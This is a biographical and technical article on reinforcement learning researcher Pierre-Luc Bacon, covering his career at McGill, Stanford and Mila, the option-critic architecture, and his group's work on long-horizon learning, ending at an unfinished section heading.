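# Pierre-Luc Bacon: career and research in reinforcement learning, from McGill to Mila

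## Education and appointments: McGill, Stanford, Université de Montréal and Mila

Pierre-Luc Bacon is a computer scientist at Université de Montréal and at Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute. He works on reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program or a robot) learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. His best-known work is the option-critic architecture, which he developed at McGill University with Jean Harb and Doina Precup. It lets an agent learn options, which are courses of action lasting several steps, directly from the reward of its task. Bacon earned his master's degree and doctorate at McGill, held a postdoctoral position at Stanford and joined Université de Montréal in December 2019. He leads a group there that studies decisions with delayed consequences. He also co-authored a study with FAR.AI, an AI safety research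 organisation, on whether larger language models are harder to attack.

### How reinforcement learning works

In *Constructing Temporal Abstractions Autonomously in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Bacon and Precup describe an agent that makes observations, chooses actions and receives a numerical reward as feedback, but isn't told which action was correct. Its goal is to maximize its expected total reward.

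Someone who has just moved to a city might have to walk to a new office without a map. She picks a street at every corner and earns ten points only when she reaches the office. In reinforcement learning, each corner is a state, each choice of street is an action, and the points are the reward. After a few mornings she has a habit for every corner, such as turning left at the bakery and going straight on at the bank. Together these habits are her policy, the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. In software the rule is often a neural network, and it usually includes some randomness. If she goes straight on at the bank nine mornings in ten and tries the side street on the tenth, she may find a short cut that she would have missed by always following the same route.

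So far every route that ends at the office is as good as every other, since each earns ten points. The discount factor changes that. It is a number below 1, for which researchers write γ, and it multiplies a reward's weight once for each step the reward lies in the future. An agent that receives the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, an office ten blocks away is worth about 3.5 points to the walker now, and one twenty blocks away about 1.2, so she prefers the shorter route. In his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Representation Learning*, Bacon (2018) compares the discount factor to an inflation rate. He also gives a mathematical reason for discounting. Without it, an agent that never stops may collect an unlimited total, and then "maximise the total" has no clear meaning. If no single reward is larger than R, the discounted total cannot exceed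 R/(1 − γ), which is 10R when γ is 0.9.

γ also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. From a hundred blocks away, the ten points are worth about 0.0003 at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 3.7 at 0.99, so an agent with the lower discount factor has almost no reason to set out.

A value function estimates the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent can expect from a given situation under a given policy. For the walker, it gives each corner a number, so she can judge a turn long before she reaches the office. Suppose she values the corner by the bakery at 5 points. One morning she turns left there, earns nothing on the way, and reaches a corner she values at 8. One step earlier, those 8 points are worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so her estimate for the bakery corner was 2.2 too low. She raises it part of the way to 7.2 and becomes more likely to turn left there. Researchers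 call this method temporal-difference learning, and they call the gap of 2.2 the temporal-difference error. Richard Sutton introduced the method in the 1980s.

The city is formally a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each state and action. The agent, here the walker, doesn't know the probabilities or the reward rule, but it can learn from its trips without a map. Bacon's thesis distinguishes policy evaluation, in which the agent estimates the values under a fixed policy, from control, in which it looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

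### McGill University

Bacon submitted his master's thesis in computer science, *On the Bottleneck Concept for Options Discovery* (Bacon, 2013), at McGill on 30 October 2013. In it, he looked for useful options by locating an environment's bottlenecks, such as the doorways between rooms. For the rest of his time at McGill, he kept working on how a program can find options for itself.

His supervisor for both degrees was Doina Precup, a McGill professor also affiliated with Mila and the AI company DeepMind. She had helped create his research subject, the options framework, in a 1999 paper with Sutton and Satinder Singh. *The Option-Critic Architecture* builds on that paper. She was later in the first group of 29 Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, according to McGill Reporter's *Six McGill researchers named Canada CIFAR AI (CCAI) Chairs*.

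Bacon's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Representation Learning*, is dated June 2018. It treats the discovery of good options as a representation learning problem, and its central proposal is the option-critic architecture. Joelle Pineau, David Meger and Ross Otto sat on the thesis committee. In his acknowledgements, Bacon mentions visits to the University of Alberta and "inspiring and fruitful discussions" there with Sutton, Martha White, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. By the time he graduated, he had worked for at least five years with one of the researchers who introduced the options framework and had discussed his ideas with another, Sutton.

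CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, lists two awards for Bacon, both from 2017, when he was still a doctoral student. One came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the field's large annual conferences. Bacon, Harb and Precup received its "AAAI-17 Outstanding Student Paper Award" for the option-critic paper. According to McGill University's *Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb, and Doina Precup are awarded the prestigious AAAI* (2017), the conference received 2,590 submissions that year and accepted 638. Reviewers who did not know the authors' names nominated papers, and a smaller group of senior committee members without conflicts of interest chose the winner.

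*Training AI to reason*, a CIFAR profile of Bacon (Davidson, 2020), mistakenly places the award at the 32nd AAAI conference. The 2017 meeting was the 31st, and the student prize at the 32nd, in 2018, went to a different paper.

*Learning with options that terminate off-policy* won the other award, the Best Paper Award of the Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Workshop at the 2017 Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning meeting. Its first author, Harutyunyan, presented it in *Best Paper Award and Talk*. Bacon was the third of five authors and Precup the fourth.

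### Stanford University

After his doctorate, Bacon became a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with Emma Brunskill, whose group works on sequential decisions under uncertainty and on personalised learning. He thanks her in his thesis, so he already knew her, or at least her advice. Stanford's *Group* page lists him as a former postdoc who went on to an assistant professorship in Montréal, but gives no dates. The position must fall roughly between his thesis of June 2018 and his arrival in Montréal in December 2019, so it lasted a year and a half at most if he finished his doctorate before he started.

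According to Davidson, he worked on learning over long horizons, off-policy learning and temporal abstraction at the Stanford AI for Human Impact Lab. Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from experience that a different policy produced. The walker, for example, would estimate how good the river route is from mornings when she mostly took the high street. Temporal abstraction, which means representing behaviour in stretches longer than one step, was a subject he had already worked on at McGill. Learning over long horizons became the main theme of his own group.

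### Université de Montréal, Mila and IVADO

Bacon joined the Department of Computer Science and Operations Research (DIRO, its French initials) at Université de Montréal in December 2019, according to IVADO's *Pierre-Luc Bacon* profile. His first faculty position was as an assistant professor there.

He is also a core academic member of Mila, according to its *Pierre-Luc Bacon* profile. Mila is one of Canada's three national AI institutes, with Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto, and most of its researchers hold posts at Quebec universities. It grew quickly after Canada adopted a national AI strategy in 2017. In a 2021 piece for CIFAR, Sandusky quoted a statement that Mila's community had grown from "a handful of professors and students" to more than 800 professors and researchers. IVADO, his other affiliation, is a consortium led by Université de Montréal that links several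 Quebec universities and supports research, training and work with industry in AI and data science.

Bacon is probably now an associate professor, although his official profiles differ on his rank. Mila's English profile has "Associate Professor" in the heading but "assistant professor" in the biography, and CIFAR's *Pierre-Luc Bacon* profile also has "Assistant Professor". The best evidence is the French version of Mila's *Pierre-Luc Bacon* profile, where the heading and biography both give *professeur agrégé*, the Quebec equivalent of associate professor. Mila most likely updated the French text and the English heading after a promotion but did not revise the English biography.

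Neither institution gives a date for the promotion. Bacon was an assistant professor when CIFAR profiled him in April 2020. He was an associate professor by 2026, since the English Mila profile with the new heading lists work that he and four colleagues presented at that year's NeurIPS conference. CIFAR's profile gives the older rank alongside a line about a renewal in 2025, but this is weak evidence that he was still an assistant professor that year, because CIFAR could have added the line without updating the paragraph beneath it.

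### The Canada CIFAR AI Chair

Bacon also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. CIFAR is a Toronto-based research organisation that helps carry out the federal government's AI strategy, and the chairs are the centrepiece of that strategy. A chair provides five years of renewable funding to run a research programme and train students. Holders keep their university posts. The three institutes nominate candidates, and international reviewers assess them.

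On 9 December 2019, CIFAR announced 34 new chairs, including Bacon, bringing the total to 80. Davidson (2019), in *Canada’s top international AI talent grows to 80*, lists him among the researchers the programme had recruited rather than persuaded to stay. CIFAR's profile of him gives 2020 as the year of his appointment, which is consistent with the announcement if his term began weeks or months later.

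CIFAR does not state how much each chair receives, but it had set aside 86.5 million dollars for the programme by then. If the whole sum went to those 80 people, each would receive about 1.1 million over five years. Holders seem to value most the freedom that comes with the money. Liam Paull, a roboticist at Université de Montréal, told Brooks (2025), in *Advancing AI research in Canada*, that the funds are unrestricted and let him and his students follow their curiosity. Csaba Szepesvári of the University of Alberta told Brooks (2025), in *Strengthening Canada’s AI talent ecosystem*, that his students now depend less on teaching assistantships and have more time for research. Both were speaking in CIFAR's own publicity, which is unlikely to include complaints, but the benefits they name are specific.

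Mila's biography calls the appointment a "Facebook CIFAR AI Chair", an older name for the same chair. In September 2017 Facebook committed 2.625 million US dollars to CIFAR over five years, partly to pay for a chair at Mila, according to CNW's *Facebook announces major AI commitment to CIFAR* (2017). Bacon's chair and that of Siva Reddy, a language researcher at McGill, were the two December 2019 chairs named after the company. CIFAR said at the time that both researchers would work in university laboratories with "total research independence". Facebook's five-year commitment would have ended in 2022, and CIFAR now lists Bacon as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair.

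CIFAR's profile of Bacon also lists a renewal in 2025, five years after his appointment, as the programme's terms would suggest. However, he is not among the ten returning chairs CIFAR announced on 2 October 2025. He is also not named in the announcements of April 2025, July 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *New and returning AI talent at CIFAR*) or December 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*), or among the 42 appointments and renewals reported in May 2026 (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*).

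Bacon's absence from all five announcements is poor evidence that his chair has lapsed. Reddy, Irina Rish and Sarath Chandar, who received their chairs in the same December 2019 group, are also missing from the announcements, yet all three are still on CIFAR's current list of chairs. Bacon is on that list too, and it is recent enough to include people whom CIFAR first appointed in May 2026. Only a single line in his profile mentions the 2025 renewal, but it is easy to believe because he is still listed more than a year after a first five-year term would normally have ended.

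## Can an agent learn its own options? The doctoral work

The walker from the previous section chose afresh at every corner. Once she knows the city, she is more likely to decide to follow the river to the bridge, and then not decide anything else until she gets there. In the options framework, that stretch of behaviour is an option, and it has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option (for the walker, any corner on the river);
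- an internal policy π, which gives the probability of each action while the option runs (keep to the riverside path);
- a termination function β, which gives the probability that the option stops when the agent enters a state (1 at the bridge, perhaps 0.2 at a corner that often floods, 0 elsewhere).

An agent also needs a policy over options to pick the next option whenever one stops. In the usual scheme, known as call-and-return, the agent follows the chosen option's internal policy and, at each new state, stops with a probability given by β. A trip of forty corners might then need only four or five choices of option.

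When Bacon began his doctorate, researchers knew how to learn and plan with options written by hand, but they had no good general way for an agent to find its own.

### Subgoals first, or everything at once

Most researchers who tried this first looked for subgoals, meaning states worth reaching, and then trained one option to reach each of them, with a separate reward for getting there. Doorways were the standard example, because every successful route between two rooms crosses one. Some researchers looked for the states that appeared most often on successful routes. Others represented the environment as a graph and searched for the states that joined its well-connected regions. Bacon's master's thesis on bottlenecks belonged to this line of work.

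The best argument for subgoals is that an agent can reuse them. An agent that has learned to reach every door in a building can use that skill on later tasks, even when the goal moves. The evidence for this has grown since Bacon's doctorate. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, covers methods that derive options from how an environment's states connect, without using the task's reward. In 2023 work by Martin Klissarov and Marlos Machado, such options still helped after both the goal and the layout had changed. They also help an agent explore, which matters most when rewards are rare.

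The survey also describes skill chaining, which works backwards from the goal. The agent learns one option that reaches the goal, then a second that reaches the region where the first reliably succeeds, and so on back to the starting point. Each option ends where another can begin, so a planner can use them in sequence.

Bacon, Harb and Precup argued in *The Option-Critic Architecture* that searching for subgoals is combinatorial and therefore scales badly, and that learning to reach a single subgoal can take as much data and computation as solving the whole task. Bacon adds in his thesis that options which are each optimal for their own subgoal may not be optimal together. For example, the walker may know the quickest way to the bridge and still be late, because the best route to the office crosses the river somewhere else.

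They proposed instead to learn the internal policies, the termination functions and the policy over options all at once, from the task's reward. The designer specifies only the number of options. Bottlenecks could still emerge, but only if they helped the agent earn reward.

### How option-critic learns

The architecture has an actor, which holds the options and the policy over them, and a critic, which estimates values.

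The agent is in state s and has chosen option o, usually the one with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. It draws an action a from the option's internal policy, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. The critic then compares its earlier estimate of that action's value, Q(s, o, a), with a target:

r + γ[(1 − β(s′, o)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′, o) max Q(s′, o′)]

The bracket covers both possible outcomes: the option continues with probability 1 − β, and the agent can expect the option's own value in s′, or it stops with probability β, and the agent can expect the value of the best option available there. Suppose the option is worth 4 in the new state, the best available option is worth 5, β is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and the step earned no reward. The target is then 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5), or 4.05. If the critic had estimated 3.5, it would correct for a temporal-difference error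 of 0.55.

Next the actor changes the option itself. Two theorems in the paper give the direction in which a small change to an option's parameters most increases the expected return, J. For the internal policy, with parameters θ, the gradient is

∇J = Σ μ(s, o) Σ ∇π(a | s, o) Q(s, o, a)

where the outer sum runs over pairs of states and options, the inner sum over actions, and μ gives more weight to pairs that the agent meets often and soon. In words, the agent should make an action more likely in proportion to its value. This is the ordinary rule for improving a policy, except that Q(s, o, a) includes everything that happens after the option ends. A subgoal method judges an action only by whether it helps to reach the subgoal.

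For the termination function, with its own parameters, the gradient is

∇J = −Σ μ(s′, o) ∇β(s′, o) A(s′, o), where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of choosing an option again in s′, and A is the advantage of continuing with the current option. The update makes termination less likely when continuing is worth more than choosing again, and more likely when it is worth less.

In the example above, the advantage is 4 − 5 = −1. Suppose β = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), where w is a single weight that starts at 0. Then β starts at 0.5, and its slope with respect to w is 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weight rises by 0.25 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.0625, which raises β, the probability of stopping, to about 0.516. After many such visits, the option will nearly always stop there and the better one will take over.

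### Four rooms, Pinball and Atari

The first experiment in *The Option-Critic Architecture* used a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. A third of the time, moves failed and sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. After 1,000 episodes, the experimenters moved the goal from a doorway to a random place in the lower right room. On average over 350 runs, the option-critic agent learned the original task about as quickly as two agents that used only single-step actions, and it recovered faster after the goal moved. Its options tended to stop near the doorways, although the experimenters had not marked doorways as important.

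Bacon repeated the experiment in his thesis with 5,000 runs and between two and eight options. Agents with more options learned a little more slowly at first, since they had more to learn, but faster once the goal moved. This is some evidence that options learned from one task's reward can also be reused, which had been the main advantage claimed for subgoals. The evidence is limited because the new goal was in the same building.

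Pinball is harder because the agent steers a ball with momentum through a maze of obstacles, and position and velocity vary continuously. With two, three or four options, the agent had learned a near-optimal set within 40 episodes. In skill chaining, by comparison, each new option has a 10-episode trial period before the agent can use it.

The largest test was on four Atari games: Asterix, Ms. Pacman, Seaquest and Zaxxon. Harb wrote the Atari code and ran the experiments, which Bacon describes in his thesis as "key to its success". A single neural network took in the last four screen images and produced the option values, internal policies and termination probabilities for eight options. The paper reports that the network beat the original DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing network, in every game but Ms. Pacman.

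That result looks weaker in the thesis. Bacon repeats the claim there, but in his table of averages over five runs, option-critic beat DeepMind's published 2015 scores only in Asterix, by 7,064 to 6,012. In Seaquest its better version scored 5,162 against 5,286, and in Zaxxon 4,082 against 4,977. The safer conclusion is that an agent could learn options from raw images and stay roughly competitive in these games, which was still new.

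### Why the options shrink

If the agent always picks the best option when it chooses afresh, V(s′) is the value of the best option. The advantage is therefore zero when the current option is the best one and negative otherwise, so the update can make termination more likely but never less likely. Value estimates shift during learning, and whenever another option briefly looks better, the update shortens the current option a little, and later updates never lengthen it again.

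The theorem is correct, but the objective causes a problem. An agent that can choose a new action at every step can already earn the highest possible return, so options that each last one step can be optimal. In the Atari experiments in *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017), the termination rate quickly rose to 100% when nothing discouraged termination. Sometimes one option instead runs for the whole episode, which also defeats the purpose of having options.

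The doorway result in four rooms depended partly on a lucky choice of this kind. Bacon found that setting up the termination functions with all weights at zero and no constant term was enough to keep the options from collapsing. When he added a constant term, the options terminated almost immediately.

The first remedy, which the original paper used for Atari, was to add a margin of 0.01 to the advantage. If the current option is worth 4.995 and the best one 5, the advantage rises from −0.005 to +0.005, so the update makes the option last longer. An option worth 4 still has an advantage of −0.99, so the update makes it end sooner. In the thesis, option-critic averaged 208 points in Asterix without the margin and 7,064 with it. But the margin was ad hoc, since the paper gave no principle for setting its size.

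### A price on deciding

Harb and colleagues took a principle from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality: a decision maker has limited time and computing power, so a good decision procedure has to be accurate without using much of either. Choosing an option may take a lot of computation, while following one takes little. They therefore penalized the agent with a deliberation cost, η, each time an option stopped.

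Longer options spread that penalty over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, its average penalty per step is η(1 − γκ). With γ at 0.99, that average is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9.

When they subtracted the expected charge from the reward and worked through the value equations again, the termination update used A + η instead of the advantage A alone. If the agent counts only the next charge, this is exactly the old margin. An agent that also counts future charges can accept a switch now to avoid several later.

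In Amidar, an Atari game played on a grid of paths, the agent with the cost kept to one option for long stretches and switched mainly at intersections. The effect on scores is less clear. In the paper, a cost of 0.02, counting only the next charge, raised the score from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero and from 1,950 to 5,400 in Asterix. Bacon's averages over five runs at the same setting show a smaller but still large gain in Hero, from 12,254 to 22,692, and almost none in Asterix, from 7,543 to 7,799.

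The right value of η also varies from game to game, because its effect depends on its size relative to the rewards. If it is too high, the agent keeps following options it should drop. The designer also picks η, while the bounded-rationality argument is about the time and computation that thinking actually takes. Bacon acknowledges this in the thesis and suggests measuring the computation an agent uses, or letting the environment keep changing while it thinks, so that a slow decision has consequences.

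### Options as preconditioners

The thesis also gives a mathematical account of what options are for. Under a fixed policy, the values of all states satisfy v = r + γPv, where P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Rearranged, this is an ordinary system of linear equations:

(I − γP)v = r

Numerical analysts often solve such systems by repeated approximation, and they speed this up with a preconditioner, a matrix that transforms the system into an easier one with the same solution. Bacon shows that planning with options has the same structure. Predicting where an option will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way lets one update replace many single-step updates.

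The comparison also shows why good options are hard to define. The perfect preconditioner is the inverse of I − γP, which gives the answer at once, but computing it amounts to solving the original problem. A useful preconditioner must save more work than it takes to build. Options built for a single task may easily take more work than they save. They are more likely to be worthwhile when the work of building them is spread over many tasks, and Bacon names learning across many tasks as an important next step. This brings him close to the researchers who favoured subgoals, although he would have the agent learn its options differently.

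### What later researchers made of it

Option-critic learned every part of an option's definition except where the option could start. It assumed that every option could start anywhere, which the original paper called perhaps the method's biggest remaining limitation. The walker could begin "follow the river" on a street with no river in sight. In his thesis, Bacon sketched a function that would weight the options by state, and in 2020 Khimya Khetarpal, Bacon and three colleagues developed a similar idea as interest functions. As *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes it, the agent multiplies the probability of choosing each option by a learned interest between 0 and 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two options would otherwise be equally likely and their interests are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent picks the first nine times in ten and the second one time in ten. The interest is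 a smooth function, so the agent can learn it by the same gradient method as everything else.

The survey rates option-critic favourably overall on transfer. Several later groups found that options learned with it carried over to changed tasks in simulated locomotion and 3D navigation. The survey also credits the method with producing options that people can interpret. But it notes that learning from the task's reward works poorly when that reward is rare, and that subgoal methods have an advantage in such cases. It also still counts the collapse of options as an open problem, since the deliberation cost needs a new value for each environment.

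Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, tried to remove that need by replacing the fixed cost with one that the agent learns. This cost is the amount by which the current option's value exceeds that of the best alternative, or zero if it doesn't. If the current option is worth 5 and the best alternative is worth 4, the cost is 1 and the option tends to continue. If those values are swapped, the cost is zero and the option tends to stop.

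In the four-rooms task, plain option-critic's options lasted 1.46 steps on average. A fixed cost of 0.01 raised this to 2.33 steps but did not shorten the agent's routes. A rival method, which bases the cost on how long an option has lasted, produced options of 27 steps, but its routes were more than twice as long as plain option-critic's. Length alone is therefore a poor measure of a good option. The learned cost gave the shortest routes, about 19 steps compared with 27 for plain option-critic. In Pinball, after the goal moved, agents with the learned cost succeeded in 52% of their first ten episodes, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed cost. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, which varied widely.

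Even with the learned cost, an option in the four-rooms environment lasted only three steps on average. An agent can learn its own options from reward, as Bacon, Harb and Precup proposed, but designers still have to add a term to the reward to make the options last.

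## What makes long-horizon learning hard? The Montréal group's research

Options reduce the number of choices between an action and its reward. In Montréal, Bacon has also studied why a long delay between the two makes learning hard. According to his Mila profile, his group investigates the "curse of the horizon", where learning and planning get harder as the time between actions and their consequences grows.

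Discounting accounts for part of the difficulty. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its weight. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 would increase that to about 61%, but the agent would still have to work out which of its 500 actions led to the reward, and its errors could build up over those 500 steps.

### Where the name comes from

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) introduced the name for a narrower problem, by analogy with the "curse of dimensionality" in dynamic programming. The paper deals with off-policy estimation, which for the walker means judging the river route from her mornings on the high street. The standard tool is importance sampling. For each corner of a recorded trip, it divides the probability of that turn under the new policy by its probability under the old one, then multiplies the trip's reward by all of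 these ratios.

Suppose a trip has 20 corners with two streets at each. The old policy picks each street half the time, and the new one picks the left street nine times in ten. A recorded trip that went left at every corner has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, but only about one in a million trips does this. A trip that went left at half the corners has a weight of about 0.00004. The estimate depends almost entirely on a few rare trips, and it gets less reliable with every extra corner.

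Researchers had proposed two remedies. One weights each reward only by the turns that came before it. The other compares how often each policy reaches a given corner and makes a given turn, which avoids the long product. While at Stanford, Bacon studied both with Yao Liu and Emma Brunskill. Their 2019 paper, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, shows that neither is certain to reduce the variance. In one two-step example, the variance was 0.23 with plain importance sampling, 0.27 with the first remedy and 0.32 with the second, because errors at different steps can reinforce each other.

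Under mild assumptions, the variance of plain importance sampling grows exponentially with the horizon, but under further conditions the remedies limit that growth to roughly the square of the horizon. These results assume the second remedy's ratios are known exactly. In practice an agent has to estimate them, which adds error.

### Networks that stop learning

Much of the Montréal work explores another possibility, that the agent may already have the experience it needs but its neural network can no longer learn from it. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) describes one cause, a tendency to overfit early experience at the expense of later experience. Bacon was one of the paper's five authors.

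In their first test, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, and they updated its network 100,000 times on those alone before resuming normal training. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. In the second, they trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it did badly. They then gave all its recorded experience to a fresh copy of the same agent, which learned quickly. This showed that the data was good enough and that the problem was in the first agent's network.

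They addressed this by regularly resetting the last few layers of the network to random values while keeping the stored experience. On 26 Atari games, this raised the score of an agent called SPR from 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is human performance. On a set of simulated control tasks scored out of 1,000, it raised one agent from 501 to 656 and another from 569 to 762. The gains were largest when agents reused their data heavily. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled one agent's score.

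Performance collapses briefly after each reset, which would be unacceptable in a machine doing real work, and the designer has to choose how often to reset and how many layers to reset. The success of resets also doesn't prove that early data causes the problem. Other researchers had found that networks lose flexibility because they are trained on targets built from their own changing predictions, and a reset would help with that too. Nikishin and colleagues thought the two effects probably reinforced each other.

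In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, again including Bacon, looked for a cause that designers could remove without erasing anything. A network learns by passing a correction backwards through its layers, and each layer rescales it. If every layer halves the correction, about 0.1% is left after ten layers. Deep networks coped well with ordinary image recognition, but when the researchers periodically reshuffled the image labels, the corrections shrank and the deep networks stopped recovering. Reinforcement learning resembles the reshuffled case because the data and targets change whenever the policy does.

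They added connections that carried the image features directly to every later layer, so corrections had a short path back. They also switched to a different optimiser, Kron, which takes the curvature of the error into account when it adjusts the weights. This is a form of preconditioning, the idea Bacon had used in his thesis to explain options. With both changes, the PQN agent did better in 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median improvement of 83%. PPO, a widely used method, did better in 84% of the games, with a median improvement of 31%. Kron needs more computation than standard optimisers, and the experimenters did not have enough computing power to test the largest networks.

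Two other findings make it less clear that shrinking corrections are the main obstacle. Park and colleagues (2025) found that, on hard tasks with recorded data, most of the improvement came from methods that shorten the effective horizon, including hierarchical ones. Creus Castanyer and colleagues added their changes to Park's algorithms, and most of the algorithms improved further. In the task with the rarest rewards, several methods that had largely failed became nearly optimal. This suggests that the horizon and the network are separate problems, and that fixing both helps more than fixing either one.

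The second finding comes from Bacon's co-authors. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, listed on the French version of his Mila profile, reports that larger networks also train well if the designer randomly removes a fixed share of their weights before training. If such different fixes all work, there are probably several faults, or one that nobody has yet described properly.

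### Learning signals through a world model

An agent can also learn from a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to its actions. The agent uses the model to simulate a sequence of actions, adds up the predicted rewards, and works backwards through the predictions to find how each action should change. Engineers have long used a similar method, called trajectory optimisation, when they know a system's equations.

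*Myriad* (Howe, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to bring trajectory optimisation and machine learning together. It supplied 17 continuous-time control problems from medicine, ecology, epidemiology and engineering. In one, the program sets the strength of a chemotherapy drug over time to shrink a tumour without causing too many side effects. In another, it decides how fast to vaccinate a population. Because the equations are known, trajectory optimisation gives a good reference score for judging a learning agent. Howe and colleagues also warned that the simplest version of the method may do poorly over long horizons, partly because the learning signal fades as it passes back through the time steps.

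If each predicted step multiplies the signal by 1.1, it is about 14,000 times too large after 100 steps, and if each step multiplies it by 0.9, less than 0.003% is left. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, seemed a promising solution because they connect every output directly to every earlier input.

In *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024) found that the usual transformer world model loses this advantage. It predicts the next state from all earlier states and actions. When the agent plans ahead, those earlier states are themselves predictions, so the signal can still travel back through one prediction after another. They proved that this signal can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the transformer is well behaved.

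Their alternative, the Actions World Model, predicts each future state from only the starting state and the list of actions:

ŝₜ₊₁ = g(s₁, a₁, a₂, …, aₜ)

No prediction depends on an earlier prediction, so the signal goes straight from a reward to the action. For a single layer of the kind transformers use, the worst-case limit is proportional to the cube of the horizon. Doubling the horizon makes this limit eight times larger, whereas a limit that grows exponentially would be squared.

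On eight Myriad tasks, only the transformer version of this model stayed reliable as the horizon grew. The others struggled beyond 100 steps. In a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, the transformer version gave more useful signals than the simulator's exact equations, because the exact signal explodes while the learned model smooths over the chaos and keeps the overall shape of the problem.

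The design handles chance poorly. If a bridge on the walker's route closes at random, a list of her intended turns doesn't show where she ended up. The mathematics assumes an environment without randomness, and the tasks had few variables, so the result may not carry over to a robot that sees through a camera.

*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a more recent paper on Mila's profile, raises a broader doubt about planning with world models. It describes an agent that learns to predict its environment but never plans with those predictions. The agent beat a recent method based on a world model across a varied set of control tasks, with much less computation. Learning to predict gives the network a better description of its situation, and most of the benefit in those tasks seems to have come from this.

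### Learning from recorded data

Long predictions also proved useful in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions itself. Such an agent tends to overvalue actions that aren't in the recordings, because it never gets feedback on them. Most designers respond conservatively, penalising unfamiliar actions and letting the world model predict only a few steps ahead.

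Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, questioned both habits. They started with a choice between two slot machines. The recorded data covers only one, which pays out half the time, and a sufficiently cautious agent never tries the other. Their agent trains on a range of plausible payouts for the unknown machine, so it learns to try that machine briefly and then stay with whichever is better. It loses a little if the unknown machine is worse but gains much more if that machine is a lot better.

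Without caution, something else has to control the overvaluing. When an agent predicts H steps ahead, it estimates the value of an action as

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ

where Q is its own guess about everything after that, and the part most likely to be too high. With γ at 0.99, the guess keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but only 0.7% after 500. The same shrinking weight that makes distant rewards hard to learn here protects the agent from its own optimism.

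Prediction errors accumulate over long horizons, so their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains several world models and stops predicting when their predictions differ too much, typically after 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets it was about as good as the leading conservative methods, and it achieved the best published result on seven. Versions with short horizons failed because they badly overestimated values. NEUBAY did best where the recordings were poor. When the recordings already show near-expert behaviour, there is less to gain from trying something else. Trying an unknown action is also much riskier in a hospital than in a simulator.

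An agent that tries things out has to remember what it has already tried. Tianwei Ni, a doctoral student at Université de Montréal according to Mila's *Tianwei Ni* page, works on agents that can't observe everything they need to know. So does Gaspard Lambrechts, a Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellow working jointly with Bacon at Mila and Aditya Mahajan at McGill. Lambrechts completed his doctorate at the University of Liège in 2025 under Damien Ernst. He studies training in which the critic has information that the policy won't have when it is used, such as readings from extra sensors. With Ernst and Mahajan, he showed that this removes an error that arises when different situations look the same to the agent.

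Many agents start with recordings and then continue learning in the real environment. Published results on how to do this conflict. On some tasks it is better to keep the trained policy and discard the recordings, and on others the reverse. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing the average score of the recordings with the score of the policy trained on them, and staying close to whichever is higher. If the scores are about equal, either should work.

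The rule predicted the result correctly in 45 of 63 settings and predicted the opposite in only three. Always predicting that the trained policy would do better would have been right in 27. The rule was usually right when the difference was clear, in 24 of the 32 settings where the policy was better and 19 of the 23 where the recordings were. It was right in only two of the eight close cases, although the differences there were mostly small. It also ignores how much of the environment the recordings cover, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may matter.

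Their results also suggest that a reset is worthwhile when the network has learned little worth keeping and the data is still available to learn from. When the recordings were better than the policy, erasing the whole network and relearning with the recordings beat keeping the network in 13 of 23 settings. When the policy was better, the best methods usually preserved it.

### Rewards that are hard to write

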